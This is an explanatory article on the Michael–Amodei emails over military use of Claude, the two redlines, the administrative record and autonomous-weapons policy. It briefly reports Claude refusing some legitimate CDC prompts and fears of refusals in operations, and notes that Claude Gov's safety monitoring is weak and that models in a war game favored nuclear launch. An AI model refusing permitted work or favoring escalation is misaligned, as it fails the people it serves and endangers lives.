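# The Emails Between Emil Michael and Dario Amodei over Military Use of Claude

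## Who was negotiating, over what, and how do we know what they wrote?

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Emil Michael, a senior official at the US Department of Defense, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, negotiated by email over what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's large language model. The Department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic accepted most of this but insisted on two exceptions, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which both men came to call the redlines. They never signed a deal. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal label that lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Anthropic sued in March, and the emails became public on 30 June 2026 in the government's filings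 in that lawsuit.

The administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, and the court papers use that name or the abbreviation DoW. "The Department" and "the Pentagon" refer to the same body.

### The people

Michael is under secretary of defense for research and engineering, in effect the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026), he attended Stanford law school, first worked at the Pentagon as special assistant to Defense Secretary Robert Gates, and was later chief business officer of the ride-hailing company Uber from 2013 to 2017, where he helped raise nearly $15 billion. President Trump picked him for his current post in December 2024. Michael's financial disclosures showed stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, according to *The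 emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (The Next Web, 2026).

Amodei runs Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. The company is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law allows its board to weigh safety and social effects alongside profit. Amodei has long argued in public for caution about AI.

Michael and Amodei wrote the emails, but Michael's superior, Hegseth, made "any lawful use" the standard term for the Department's AI contracts and decided to designate Anthropic.

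Sarah Heck is Anthropic's head of policy. She worked on the National Security Council staff in the Obama White House and then at the payments company Stripe, according to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*. Amodei copied her on at least one of the emails, and she later gave the court a written account of the final meeting with Hegseth.

### What the Department already had

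The military had been using Claude for over a year when the emails began. The best account of that period is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. Much of the account relies on declarations by Anthropic's staff, but the government did not contest them when it had the chance, and Judge Lin presented the facts as undisputed.

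US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. They got it mostly through cloud providers and contractors such as the data-analysis firm Palantir, which built Claude into systems the agencies already ran. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed intelligence analysis and modeling and simulation among the uses, and wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. When Anthropic sued in March 2026, it cited press reports that Claude was still the only frontier model on those networks.

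Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. The commercial Claude tends to refuse requests that involve classified documents or military operations, and Claude Gov refuses them less. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* also lists better command of languages and dialects important to national security, and better reading of cybersecurity data. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Amodei told Michael in one of the emails that the problem was almost solved.

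Anthropic protects the commercial Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. It runs software that looks for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. It also has a usage policy that lists what customers agree not to do with Claude. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software is much weaker. It records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software cannot block an answer or change how the model behaves. The usage policy for military work is only a contract term. Judge Lin found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see what the Department does with the model.

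This explains why two executives spent three months on contract wording. Apart from whatever reluctance training had left in the model, the wording was Anthropic's only means of limiting how the military used Claude. Without the surveillance clause, Anthropic would have no switch or filter to use instead.

Anthropic had already loosened the policy considerably for government customers. The general version forbids uses including designing weapons, exploiting cyber vulnerabilities and surveilling people without their consent. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions for selected agencies. By January 2026, the version that applied to the Department allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some kinds of intelligence collection. Every version had prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.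 Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, describes the second prohibition as covering lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight", a qualification that matters when the two sides argue about particular weapons.

Who had agreed to these terms is a little less clear than the complaint makes it sound. Anthropic wrote there that the Department itself had accepted both conditions. Judge Lin wrote, more narrowly, that the Department's "platform partners" had agreed to the policy, meaning the companies through which it got access to Claude. Either way the Department used Claude under those terms for about two years, and in that time its agencies went on approving Anthropic for more work:

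- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.
- In June 2025 the Department and the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government, cleared Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified work under FedRAMP, the federal security scheme for cloud products.
- In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
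- In August 2025 the General Services Administration agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

The July agreement was Anthropic's first direct contract with that office and was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was to work out with the Department where Claude would be useful and eventually design a prototype service. Google, OpenAI and xAI got similar agreements with the same limit, so the Department had three other suppliers throughout the talks. The Intercept obtained records of the Department's dealings with all four companies by suing, and drew on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

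### The demand of autumn 2025

The dispute began over an additional agreement to put a version of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department and Anthropic started discussing it in the fall of 2025. The Department told Anthropic that it would have to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses".

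Later that year, according to Anthropic, the Department demanded the same clause for all present and future deployments of Claude and sent partial contract language to that effect. Lazarus, writing on the day of Hegseth's announcement, described the demand as part of renegotiating the $200 million deal. The complaint gives a more exact order of events, in which the negotiation began with GenAI.mil and then widened to every deployment, including the classified systems where Claude was already running under the old terms. The wider demand raised the stakes for both sides. If they had failed to agree on GenAI.mil alone, Anthropic would have lost one new deployment and the Department would have kept the Claude it already had.

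Anthropic gave up most of its list of restrictions. Judge Lin wrote that the company "agreed to eliminate most restrictions", and Anthropic says it "substantially agreed" with two exceptions, but neither account lists the restrictions it dropped, so it is hard to establish exactly which they were. The form of the deal implies some of them. If the Department could do anything lawful except two named things, then the general policy's ban on designing weapons, for example, would no longer have applied to it. Dropping other items, such as the bans on human trafficking and selling illegal drugs, would have made no difference, since the law forbids those anyway.

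The term became general policy on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that ordered procurement officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. On 14 January, Michael wrote to Amodei to restart the talks after the holidays. He was now defending a clause that his superior had required for every AI supplier, so exempting Anthropic would have meant departing from that order.

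### The administrative record

The emails survive in public because of a rule about how courts review government decisions. When someone challenges an agency's decision, the agency compiles the documents on which it based that decision, certifies them and gives them to the court. The result is called the administrative record, and the judge asks whether the evidence in it permitted the agency to decide as it did. In *Anthropic v. Department of War*, No. 26-cv-01996, in the federal court in San Francisco, the government put its correspondence with Amodei at the front of the record. (Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled against it in a parallel case in September.)

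*Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) broke the story in the Wall Street Journal on the morning of 2 July and traced the emails to a filing made late on Tuesday, 30 June. On the evening of 2 July, Dellinger (2026) published a summary on the technology site Gizmodo, *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*, and posted a 346-page court file on the Internet Archive, where anyone can read it.

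Each page of the record carries a number after the letters AR. Judge Lin's citations make it possible to reconstruct most of the contents:

- AR 1–47: the emails between Michael and Amodei.
- AR 48–135: a long essay that Amodei published in January 2026, partly about surveillance and autonomous weapons.
- AR 136–151: news reports on the dispute.
- AR 152–200: an interview that Amodei gave the New York Times on 12 February.
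- AR 205–208: an article about an internal memo in which Amodei criticized the Department and OpenAI.
- AR 209–242: the papers of the designation itself, among them Michael's four-page risk assessment of 2 March.
- AR 243–255: two declarations that Michael wrote for the lawsuit later in March.
- AR 255A–255B: the social media posts of 27 February by Trump and Hegseth.
- AR 256 onward: documents from other agencies that stopped using Claude.

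The Gizmodo file contains the emails but is only part of the record, since Judge Lin cites pages as high as AR 1576. The government filed the entire record on the public docket.

These 47 pages are an incomplete account of the negotiation, much of which happened elsewhere. They contain only what Michael and Amodei wrote to each other and the Department then chose to certify as part of an administrative record. An agency compiles such a record by selecting documents relevant to one decision.

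Some of the negotiating happened in meetings. Anthropic's leaders met the Department for a negotiating session on 4 December 2025, and Judge Lin dates the correspondence from that day. *Anthropic negotiates with the Pentagon*, the copy published by Internal Tech Emails, shows that Amodei was still replying in mid-February under the subject line "Thank you for the meeting and next steps", which probably refers to the December session. The only description of that session that Judge Lin cites is Michael's, from a declaration dated 24 March 2026, more than three months later and two weeks into the lawsuit. The other important meeting took place on 24 February, between Hegseth, Amodei, Heck and others. Heck gave the account of that one, and the government has not disputed it. The court therefore had one participant's memory of each of the two most important conversations, written down for litigation.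 Telephone calls leave even less of a record, unless one of the correspondents mentions them.

The record is also missing draft contract language that the two men exchanged. When an email objects to a missing clause, readers can follow only one side of the argument and can't easily judge the objection. Dellinger, who was working from the 346 pages, described one of Amodei's sharpest objections as a response to "some apparent proposed language from the Pentagon".

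The record omits one email, which Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March 2026, the day after the date on the formal designation, saying that the two sides were close to a deal. It is a separate exhibit in the case and had been public since March, so the June release did not reveal it. A cut-off date does not explain the omission. Although a document written after a decision cannot have been a reason for it, the record contains later material. The government included an internal memorandum of 5 March on removing Anthropic's products, and both of Michael's declarations, which it added to give what its lawyers called "a fuller explanation" of the Department's reasoning. Anthropic asked the court to look beyond the record, and Judge Lin admitted the email as evidence on whether the Department's stated reasons were the real ones.

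The Next Web took its quotations from Gizmodo, so the two count as one source for what the emails contain. It also wrongly reported that an appeals court had reversed Anthropic's preliminary injunction in April. In this case, the government appealed on 2 April and then asked for a pause, which the appeals court granted, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

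The choice of quotations also affects how the tone of the emails comes across. Dellinger quoted mostly Michael's refusals and warnings, and his headline called the emails tense. Judge Lin, reading the same correspondence, quoted at length from a message of 15 January in which Amodei professed "tremendous respect and deference" for the Department's expertise, and she called the private negotiations "staid and respectful". The quotations are compatible, since a polite email can contain an ultimatum, but a reader who knows only the press excerpts will expect a more heated exchange than the one she described.

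## How did the correspondence run from December to mid-February?

The emails began on 4 December 2025, stopped for several weeks around the holidays, and resumed in mid-January, when the two sides still disagreed about the redlines. By mid-February, Michael had offered Anthropic "one more chance", and Amodei had written late on a Sunday night to explain what the company had meant by its contract language.

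| Date | Who | What they did or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Both sides | Met to negotiate and began the email exchange |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth, to his own Department | Ordered "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days |
| 14 January | Michael to Amodei | Asked to resume the talks and hoped for a revised position |
| 15 January | Amodei to Michael | Explained Anthropic's proposed limits at length and asked the Department to accept them |
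| Probably between 15 January and 15 February | Michael to Amodei | Rejected the limits and asked for agreement on principles, to be turned into legal language afterwards |
| 12 February | Amodei, to the New York Times | Gave an interview on AI in surveillance and weapons |
| 15 February | Amodei to Michael | Asked him to look again at what Anthropic intended |

The date of Michael's rejection is an estimate. Dellinger quotes the message without a date but places it after Amodei's January reply. In the rejection, Michael wrote of principles "that would lead to legal language". On 15 February Amodei looked back on a "back and forth on legal language", so Michael probably sent his message before that exchange.

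### December

The 4 December meeting seems to have gone badly. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about a missile attack outraged Michael in early December, so the exchange happened at or around the time of that meeting.

After the talks failed, Michael described on the Ruthless podcast how he came to call Anthropic in. The military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) published a transcript in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. Michael said he took over the AI portfolio six months into his job, read the contracts, and found 25 pages of restrictions. He told Anthropic that this had to change and that the Department would use the model for all lawful purposes. He remembered about 20 people from his side listening as the two sides argued over the missile question, including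 former soldiers who "were about to lose it".

This is Michael's own recollection, told to sympathetic hosts, and he said that Anthropic denied part of it. But it helps explain his impatience in the emails. Although he complained about 25 pages, the emails were mostly about the two redlines, so much of what had annoyed him in the old contracts was probably no longer in dispute.

The talks then stalled for weeks, partly because Amodei fell ill in December, according to Ramkumar and colleagues. Michael resumed the correspondence in mid-January.

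### Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January

While the emails were on hold, Hegseth put the Department's demand into a written order, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It went to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and the directors of defense agencies, so it bound Michael and the officials who write contracts. The order was one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation that the Department issued on the same day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's alert *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January.

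The instruction on contracts is in the memorandum's section on "Responsible AI", under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Two other passages bore on Anthropic even more directly. Anthropic relied on a usage policy, and The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes an instruction to deploy models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

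In the other passage, Hegseth wrote that the Department had to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend, because moving too slowly was the greater danger. Amodei was about to argue that Claude's unreliability was a reason to keep it away from certain uses. Hegseth had already decided that the Department would tolerate such unreliability, so Michael had little room to be persuaded by evidence about how Claude behaved.

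But the memorandum gave procurement officials 180 days from 9 January, until 8 July 2026, so its deadline did not require an answer from Anthropic by February.

### The exchange of 14 and 15 January

Five days after the memorandum, Michael wrote to Amodei that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV" (point of view). Dellinger takes this to mean that Michael hoped Anthropic was ready to give in, and The Next Web reads it similarly. "Your revised POV" could also refer to a new proposal that Anthropic had promised in December but had not yet delivered because Amodei was ill. In that case, Michael was asking for a document as well as hoping for a concession.

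Amodei's reply slightly supports the second reading. It came the next day and explained Anthropic's proposed guardrails in detail, which would probably have taken an executive longer if he were starting from nothing. Amodei did not give up either redline in the reply.

Near the end of the email, Amodei professed deference to the Department's expertise, then wrote that the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including their "edge cases" and "failure modes". He said he was not second-guessing how the Department conducted its operations. Under this argument, Anthropic defers to the military on how to fight but can still say that Claude is unfit for a task, because it knows where the model goes wrong. It does not have to claim any opinion on whether the task is a good idea.

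Michael made his side of this argument most plainly in the podcast, where he said that when the Department buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the manufacturer does not tell it where the plane can fly. The comparison is a stronger argument against a company that objects to particular missions than against what Amodei had written. Aircraft makers do state how fast and how heavily loaded their planes can safely fly, and a warning that a model is too unreliable to choose targets is closer to that kind of limit. But Anthropic wanted to go beyond a warning and put the limits in the contract, where exceeding them would be a breach even if the Department knew the risk and chose to take it.

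The Department also had some reason to doubt that the limits were purely technical. In evidence that Judge Lin quotes, Anthropic told the court that dropping the essential usage limits would "contradict our deeply held values" and erode the purpose for which the company was founded. Unlike a technical limit, one based on values might remain even after the technology improves. Anthropic held both kinds of reason, and they were compatible, but the January email put forward the technical one, and Michael may have thought the objection was about values.

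### "One more chance"

Michael answered that the guardrails were "just not workable". He wrote that there was "one more chance to align on core principles that would lead to legal ..." before the Department decided to part ways. He wanted the two of them to agree on what the Department would be free to do, then have lawyers draft the language.

That order of work suited the Department. If the principle was that the military could do anything lawful, no clause based on it could include the redlines. Anthropic was better off discussing particular clauses, where it could offer exceptions and narrower definitions. In a follow-up, Michael also rejected Amodei's attempt to distinguish defensive from offensive weapons.

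Michael's "one more chance" message was worded as an ultimatum, a change from his hopeful tone in January, but it was less final than it sounds. The two men kept exchanging drafts, Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February, and Michael was still sending contract language in March. Michael also did not have final authority on the Department's side. Amodei's tone changes much less in the published quotations. He stays courteous and does not change his position on the redlines.

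### The complaints about "noise"

By then both men were unhappy with the press coverage, which each called "noise" in his emails. Amodei complained in particular about public statements by "senior administration officials".

Each side had given the other something to complain about. In January Amodei published his essay, in which he called for drawing "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and wrote of "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". On 12 February he discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons with the New York Times. Hegseth's memorandum had made the Department's terms public, and news reports quoted him as saying, in reference to the talks with Anthropic, that the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Other reports in January and February described both positions and cited "people familiar with the matter",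 who could have come from either side.

One leak certainly came from the government. On 15 February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported, citing a senior administration official, that the Pentagon was considering cutting ties with Anthropic. It was pressing all four of its AI suppliers to accept the same terms, including for weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations.

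Amodei's complaint may have been about this story, since he wrote to Michael that same night and the phrase "senior administration officials" fits. But Judge Lin does not date the complaint, and other stories from the preceding weeks could also have prompted it. Either way, Amodei had a fair point, since at least one official was threatening Anthropic through a reporter while Michael was negotiating with it in private.

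The effect on the emails seems to have been small, because the two men complained and then returned to the contract, but the effect on how the Department came to see Anthropic was much larger. In the Michael memo, his risk assessment of 2 March, Michael wrote that during "the final weeks of negotiations" Anthropic had used the talks for its own public relations and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He listed this among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. In the record that the Department certified as the basis for its decision, Amodei's essay and interview fill 137 pages, nearly three times as many as the emails.

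Michael's description is one-sided. Amodei did argue his case in public during the talks, and an official who thought they were confidential could reasonably have resented that. But the Department was doing the same, and Judge Lin found that both "publicly aired their views". The essay was also a general argument about AI and democracy that drew on Amodei's earlier writing, so it is hard to treat it as a tactic devised for this negotiation.

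The publicity probably also made a compromise harder. The secretary had said in public that he would not use models that restrict the military, so he could not easily sign a contract with two restrictions in it. Amodei, for his part, could not have given up the redlines soon after publishing an essay that called for "bright red lines."

### The offers to help the Department leave

Amodei also told Michael more than once that if the Department decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier, the company would help remove Claude from its systems. Judge Lin cites two places in the emails where he said this, and a declaration by an Anthropic witness. One of the two is on the same page of the record as his explanation that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He was in effect giving the Department a choice between using Claude with the two limits and removing it with Anthropic's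 help.

These offers fit poorly with the view that Anthropic was trying to control the military through its dependence on Claude, because a supplier exploiting that dependence would make leaving slow and expensive. They also make the threat in Axios much weaker, because Amodei had already said he would help with what the Pentagon was threatening to do.

The offer to help remove Claude was of limited use to Michael. In the podcast, he said the Department was "single-threaded on this one vendor" at the time and that he needed time to bring in others. Claude was reportedly still the only frontier model on the classified networks, and help with removing it would not have provided a replacement. The offer also showed Michael that Anthropic would rather lose the work than drop its redlines, which must have been unwelcome when he had just proposed a last attempt at agreement.

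Both men had said they were prepared to end the relationship, but neither did. The Department needed Claude for the time being, and Anthropic still wanted the work if it could keep the two limits.

### Amodei's email of 15 February

Amodei wrote again at 10:27 p.m. on Sunday, 15 February, copying Sarah Heck. According to the copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), he began by thanking Michael for a message and offered "a few points of clarification". He thought that "some of our intent may have gotten lost in the back and forth" over legal wording.

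The meeting mentioned in the subject line may be the 4 December session or a more recent one between the Department and Anthropic's staff.

Amodei was treating the disagreement as at least partly a misunderstanding. Lawyers had been trading clauses, which can sound broader or more suspicious than their drafters intend, and a plain explanation might show Michael that Anthropic was asking for less than he feared. An email about intent was a reasonable thing to try, since Michael had asked for a conversation about principles.

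Clarifying the proposals could only work if Michael had misread them. His earlier answer suggests that he had understood them well enough and objected to a supplier setting limits at all. He had already told Amodei that the Department did not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons, and clearer wording would not have changed that.

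## Why could the two sides not agree on autonomous weapons?

The two sides were fairly close on the weapons themselves. Anthropic was willing to let Claude automate missile defense. The Department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said on 26 February that the Department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Better drafting could have answered Michael's objections to how Anthropic's clause would work, but his main objection was that a supplier should not set such a limit at all.

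### What Anthropic proposed

The draft clauses are not public, so the best guide to them is what each side said about them. Anthropic started from its usage policy, which barred lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both the choice of target and the attack. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. Anthropic's limit would therefore have allowed a drone that steers itself to a target a soldier has chosen.

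People familiar with Anthropic's position told Albergotti that the company had also proposed to exempt missile defense from the ban. An Anthropic spokesman said every version of its contract language had allowed "missile defense and similar uses". At his meeting with Hegseth on 24 February, Amodei repeated that the Department could use Claude to automate missile defense.

That leaves two points unclear. "Similar uses" would presumably include shooting down drones and shells, but might not include shooting down a piloted aircraft. "Human oversight" could mean that a person approves each attack, or only that someone watches the weapon and can stop it. If the second was enough, Anthropic's limit was much looser than the word "ban" suggests.

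### The reliability argument

In the emails, Amodei justified the limit by telling Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said Anthropic had learned this from training and testing the model.

Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that a language model can respond in ways its trainers did not intend or repeat mistaken judgments from its training data, and that the danger grows when it acts with little human supervision. An intelligence analyst can discard a wrong answer from Claude, but nobody checks the answer before a fully autonomous weapon attacks.

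*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei cited the "basic unpredictability" of current models in a CBS News interview and said that Anthropic was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons". In his February statement, he had written that such weapons might prove critical to national defense. He had also offered to work with the Department to make them more reliable, but wrote that the Department had not accepted.

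There is little public evidence for the argument. Amodei's statement gave no error rates for Claude on targeting or similar tasks. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions a war game at King's College London in which many leading models, including versions of Claude, quickly favored launching nuclear weapons. This is some reason to distrust the models' judgment, but a simulation of nuclear escalation is weak evidence on whether Claude can tell a missile from an airliner.

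Michael could accept everything Amodei wrote about failure modes and still answer that the Department would find those failures itself and keep an unready model out of its weapons. The Department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. The reliability argument is a good reason not to put Claude in a fully autonomous weapon in early 2026, but it is a weaker reason for Anthropic, rather than the Department, to make that decision.

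If the limit on autonomous weapons depended on Claude's reliability, it should have ended once Claude became reliable enough, and someone would have had to decide when that was.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department already had a policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it last updated in January 2023. Congress's research arm summarizes it in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The directive sorts weapons by what a person does once the weapon is switched on:

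- **Autonomous**, or "human out of the loop": the weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention.
- **Human-supervised**, or "human on the loop": the weapon selects and attacks, while an operator watches and can stop it.
- **Semi-autonomous**, or "human in the loop": the weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The directive allows all three. It sets out how the Department approves autonomous weapons and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

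Judgment here means that a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, taking appropriate care and following the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The weapon can then operate by itself, without a person controlling each shot. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon over a stretch of sea, having judged that only enemy warships are there, may have met the requirement without seeing any of the targets it attacks.

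The directive is also the Department's own policy, so the Department can change it. Congress requires the secretary to report any change to the defense committees within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has not passed laws on how the Department uses AI models or how reliable they must be.

Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the Department could have put Claude into a fully autonomous weapon that had passed its approval process. If the Department had later relaxed that process, the contract would also have allowed it to use Claude in weapons approved under the looser rules. Amodei wanted a limit that would stay in place even if the policy changed.

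In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If a contract had used the term without defining it, the two sides would only have postponed their dispute until the first difficult case.

### Defensive and offensive weapons

Amodei tried to allow for cases like missile defense by treating defensive weapons differently from offensive ones. Michael rejected this. In an email that Dellinger quotes, he told Amodei that the military saw "no distinction in our world" between the two.

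He had a point, because many weapons can be used for both offense and defense, and the law of war applies the same rules to attacks in either case. Suppose Claude identifies targets for a small interceptor drone that guards an airbase. The drone carries an explosive charge that can destroy an incoming drone in the air or a truck on the ground.

| What happens | Anthropic's proposals | "All lawful uses" |
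|---|---|---|
| Claude picks out incoming drones and attacks them without anyone approving each shot | Probably allow it, as a use similar to missile defense | Allows it |
| A soldier picks a truck on the ground and Claude steers the interceptor into it | Allow it, because a person chose the target | Allows it if the strike is legal |
| Claude traces the attack to its launch crew and strikes them without anyone approving it | Bar it, unless "defense" includes hitting the launcher | Allows it if the strike is legal |
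| A piloted aircraft joins the attack and Claude shoots it down without anyone approving it | Unclear | Allows it if the strike is legal |

Directive 3000.09 would apply under either contract, so in the third case a commander would first have to judge that the interceptor could lawfully hunt for launch crews in that area.

That third case shows the problem with the word "defensive". The base commander would reasonably call killing the launch crew defense because it prevents the next wave of drones, but Anthropic would see a machine choosing people to kill. If the contract said only "defensive", the two sides would end up arguing after the strike about whether it was allowed, and both would have good grounds.

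The two sides could have dropped the word and described the targets instead. The contract might have let Claude attack missiles, drones and shells in flight without approval for each shot, and required a person to approve an attack on anything else. This rule settles all four cases. Its drawback is that the base would have to wait for someone to approve the strike on the launch crew while more drones were on their way. The Department might have objected to that delay, but both sides would have understood the rule.

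The Department also makes a similar distinction in its own policy. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 exempts certain human-supervised weapons from its senior review if they protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from very fast or massed attacks and target only equipment. Michael therefore overstated his case if he meant that the Department never treats defensive uses differently. His claim is easier to defend if he meant that a commander cannot tell from the defensive label what a particular weapon will do.

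### The missile question and the disputed phone call

Michael's second objection was that some attacks come too fast for a human to decide how to respond. He had raised this with Amodei in December as a hypothetical, and what Amodei said in reply is the most disputed fact in the negotiation.

In the version people familiar with the administration gave Albergotti, Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help, because of its rule on autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. Amodei supposedly replied that the Pentagon should contact Anthropic during the attack and check.

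Three days later, The Philadelphia Inquirer published a defense official's account, in which the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile. The official paraphrased Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out." The official also said the meeting took place the previous month, which would be January. That is probably a mistake, because the newspaper treated it as the same meeting that Albergotti had reported, and Michael later gave the date as 4 December.

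Anthropic's spokesman called the story "patently false". The company maintained that its proposals already covered missile defense, so nobody would have needed to call.

In a sworn declaration for the lawsuit on 24 March, Michael stated that "Anthropic leadership" had said at the 4 December meeting that the Department would have to "call Anthropic in real time to seek authorization for a usage exception". The passage Judge Lin quotes refers to an exception to "one of their redlines" and does not mention a missile or name Amodei. This claim is more cautious than the one officials had given reporters. Michael also cited the remark as the basis for the charge in his risk assessment that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. Judge Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

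The sworn version and Anthropic's denial can both be true, or nearly so. Anthropic could have said that missile defense was fine and that the Department should call if it ever needed some other exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but officials who had just asked about missiles in the air could easily have understood it as a demand that they call the company for permission to shoot.

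The spokesman's point about the contract language does not establish what Amodei said, because Anthropic could have offered a sensible clause and Amodei could still have answered a question badly. Michael has said that about 20 people from his side were listening, but the public accounts come from him, unnamed officials and Anthropic.

In practice, an officer would not have had to wait for Anthropic to answer the phone. The company could not shut the model down, so an officer who fired without calling would at worst have breached a contract. But a military that intends to follow its contracts cannot rely on breaking them in an emergency, so it was fair of Michael to want written permission in advance.

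If the contract made an exception for missile defense, no one would have to seek approval during a missile attack. Michael could still worry about fast attacks that nobody had thought of when writing the exception, such as a swarm of drone boats. A broader exception for any incoming uncrewed weapon would cover most of these.

By late February Anthropic had said publicly that missile defense was allowed, and Amodei had told Hegseth so in person. The Department still did not drop its demand, so the missile question cannot have been the main obstacle by then, though it had angered people in December.

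### Exceptions during operations

A Pentagon official gave Albergotti another objection: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." A commander in a fight has little time to work out whether a task falls under a ban, an exception to the ban, or a limit on that exception. The commander may not even know which model is running, since the military got Claude largely through systems that contractors had built.

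Michael disliked special terms for any one supplier because he wanted several suppliers whose models could replace one another. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that he would give them all "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". If Claude's contract differed from another company's, and one model failed and the other took over, the rules for using the system would change in the middle of an operation.

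These are reasonable concerns. Anthropic could have eased them with shorter clauses and exceptions agreed in advance, though it could not have removed them completely, because someone has to remember and check any limit. But officers already work under many limits and could probably have learned one more. Directive 3000.09 refers commanders to the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, all of which are harder to apply than a rule that a person must approve attacks on people.

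Michael also feared that Claude might refuse requests during military operations. After the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, he wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next operation. Such a refusal would come from the way Anthropic had trained the model, so deleting the weapons clause from the contract would not have made it less likely. The remedy was testing, along with the work Anthropic was already doing on Claude Gov.

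### Who sets the limit

Michael's remaining objection was that a supplier should not restrict the military more than the law does. Lazarus reported his warning that no private company should dictate the military's options. Todd Blanche, the head of the Justice Department, expressed the same view after an April court ruling in the government's favor. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, he said that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company".

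This objection applies to a narrow limit as much as to a broad one. Even if Anthropic had reduced its clause to one forbidden use that the Department had never wanted, a company would still have barred the military from something Congress had not prohibited. The Pentagon official who talked to Albergotti made almost the same point, insisting that the dispute had "nothing to do with" the Department actually using autonomous weapons. Michael seems to have thought the subject was overblown. He complained to Pirate Wires that leaks about the talks had focused on surveillance and an "autonomous weapons Skynet scary world", out of everything the two sides had discussed.

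The Department accepts some limits on automation when it sets them itself. A senior defense official told reporters in February that a human would stay in the loop on every decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09, but the Department could withdraw it without asking a supplier.

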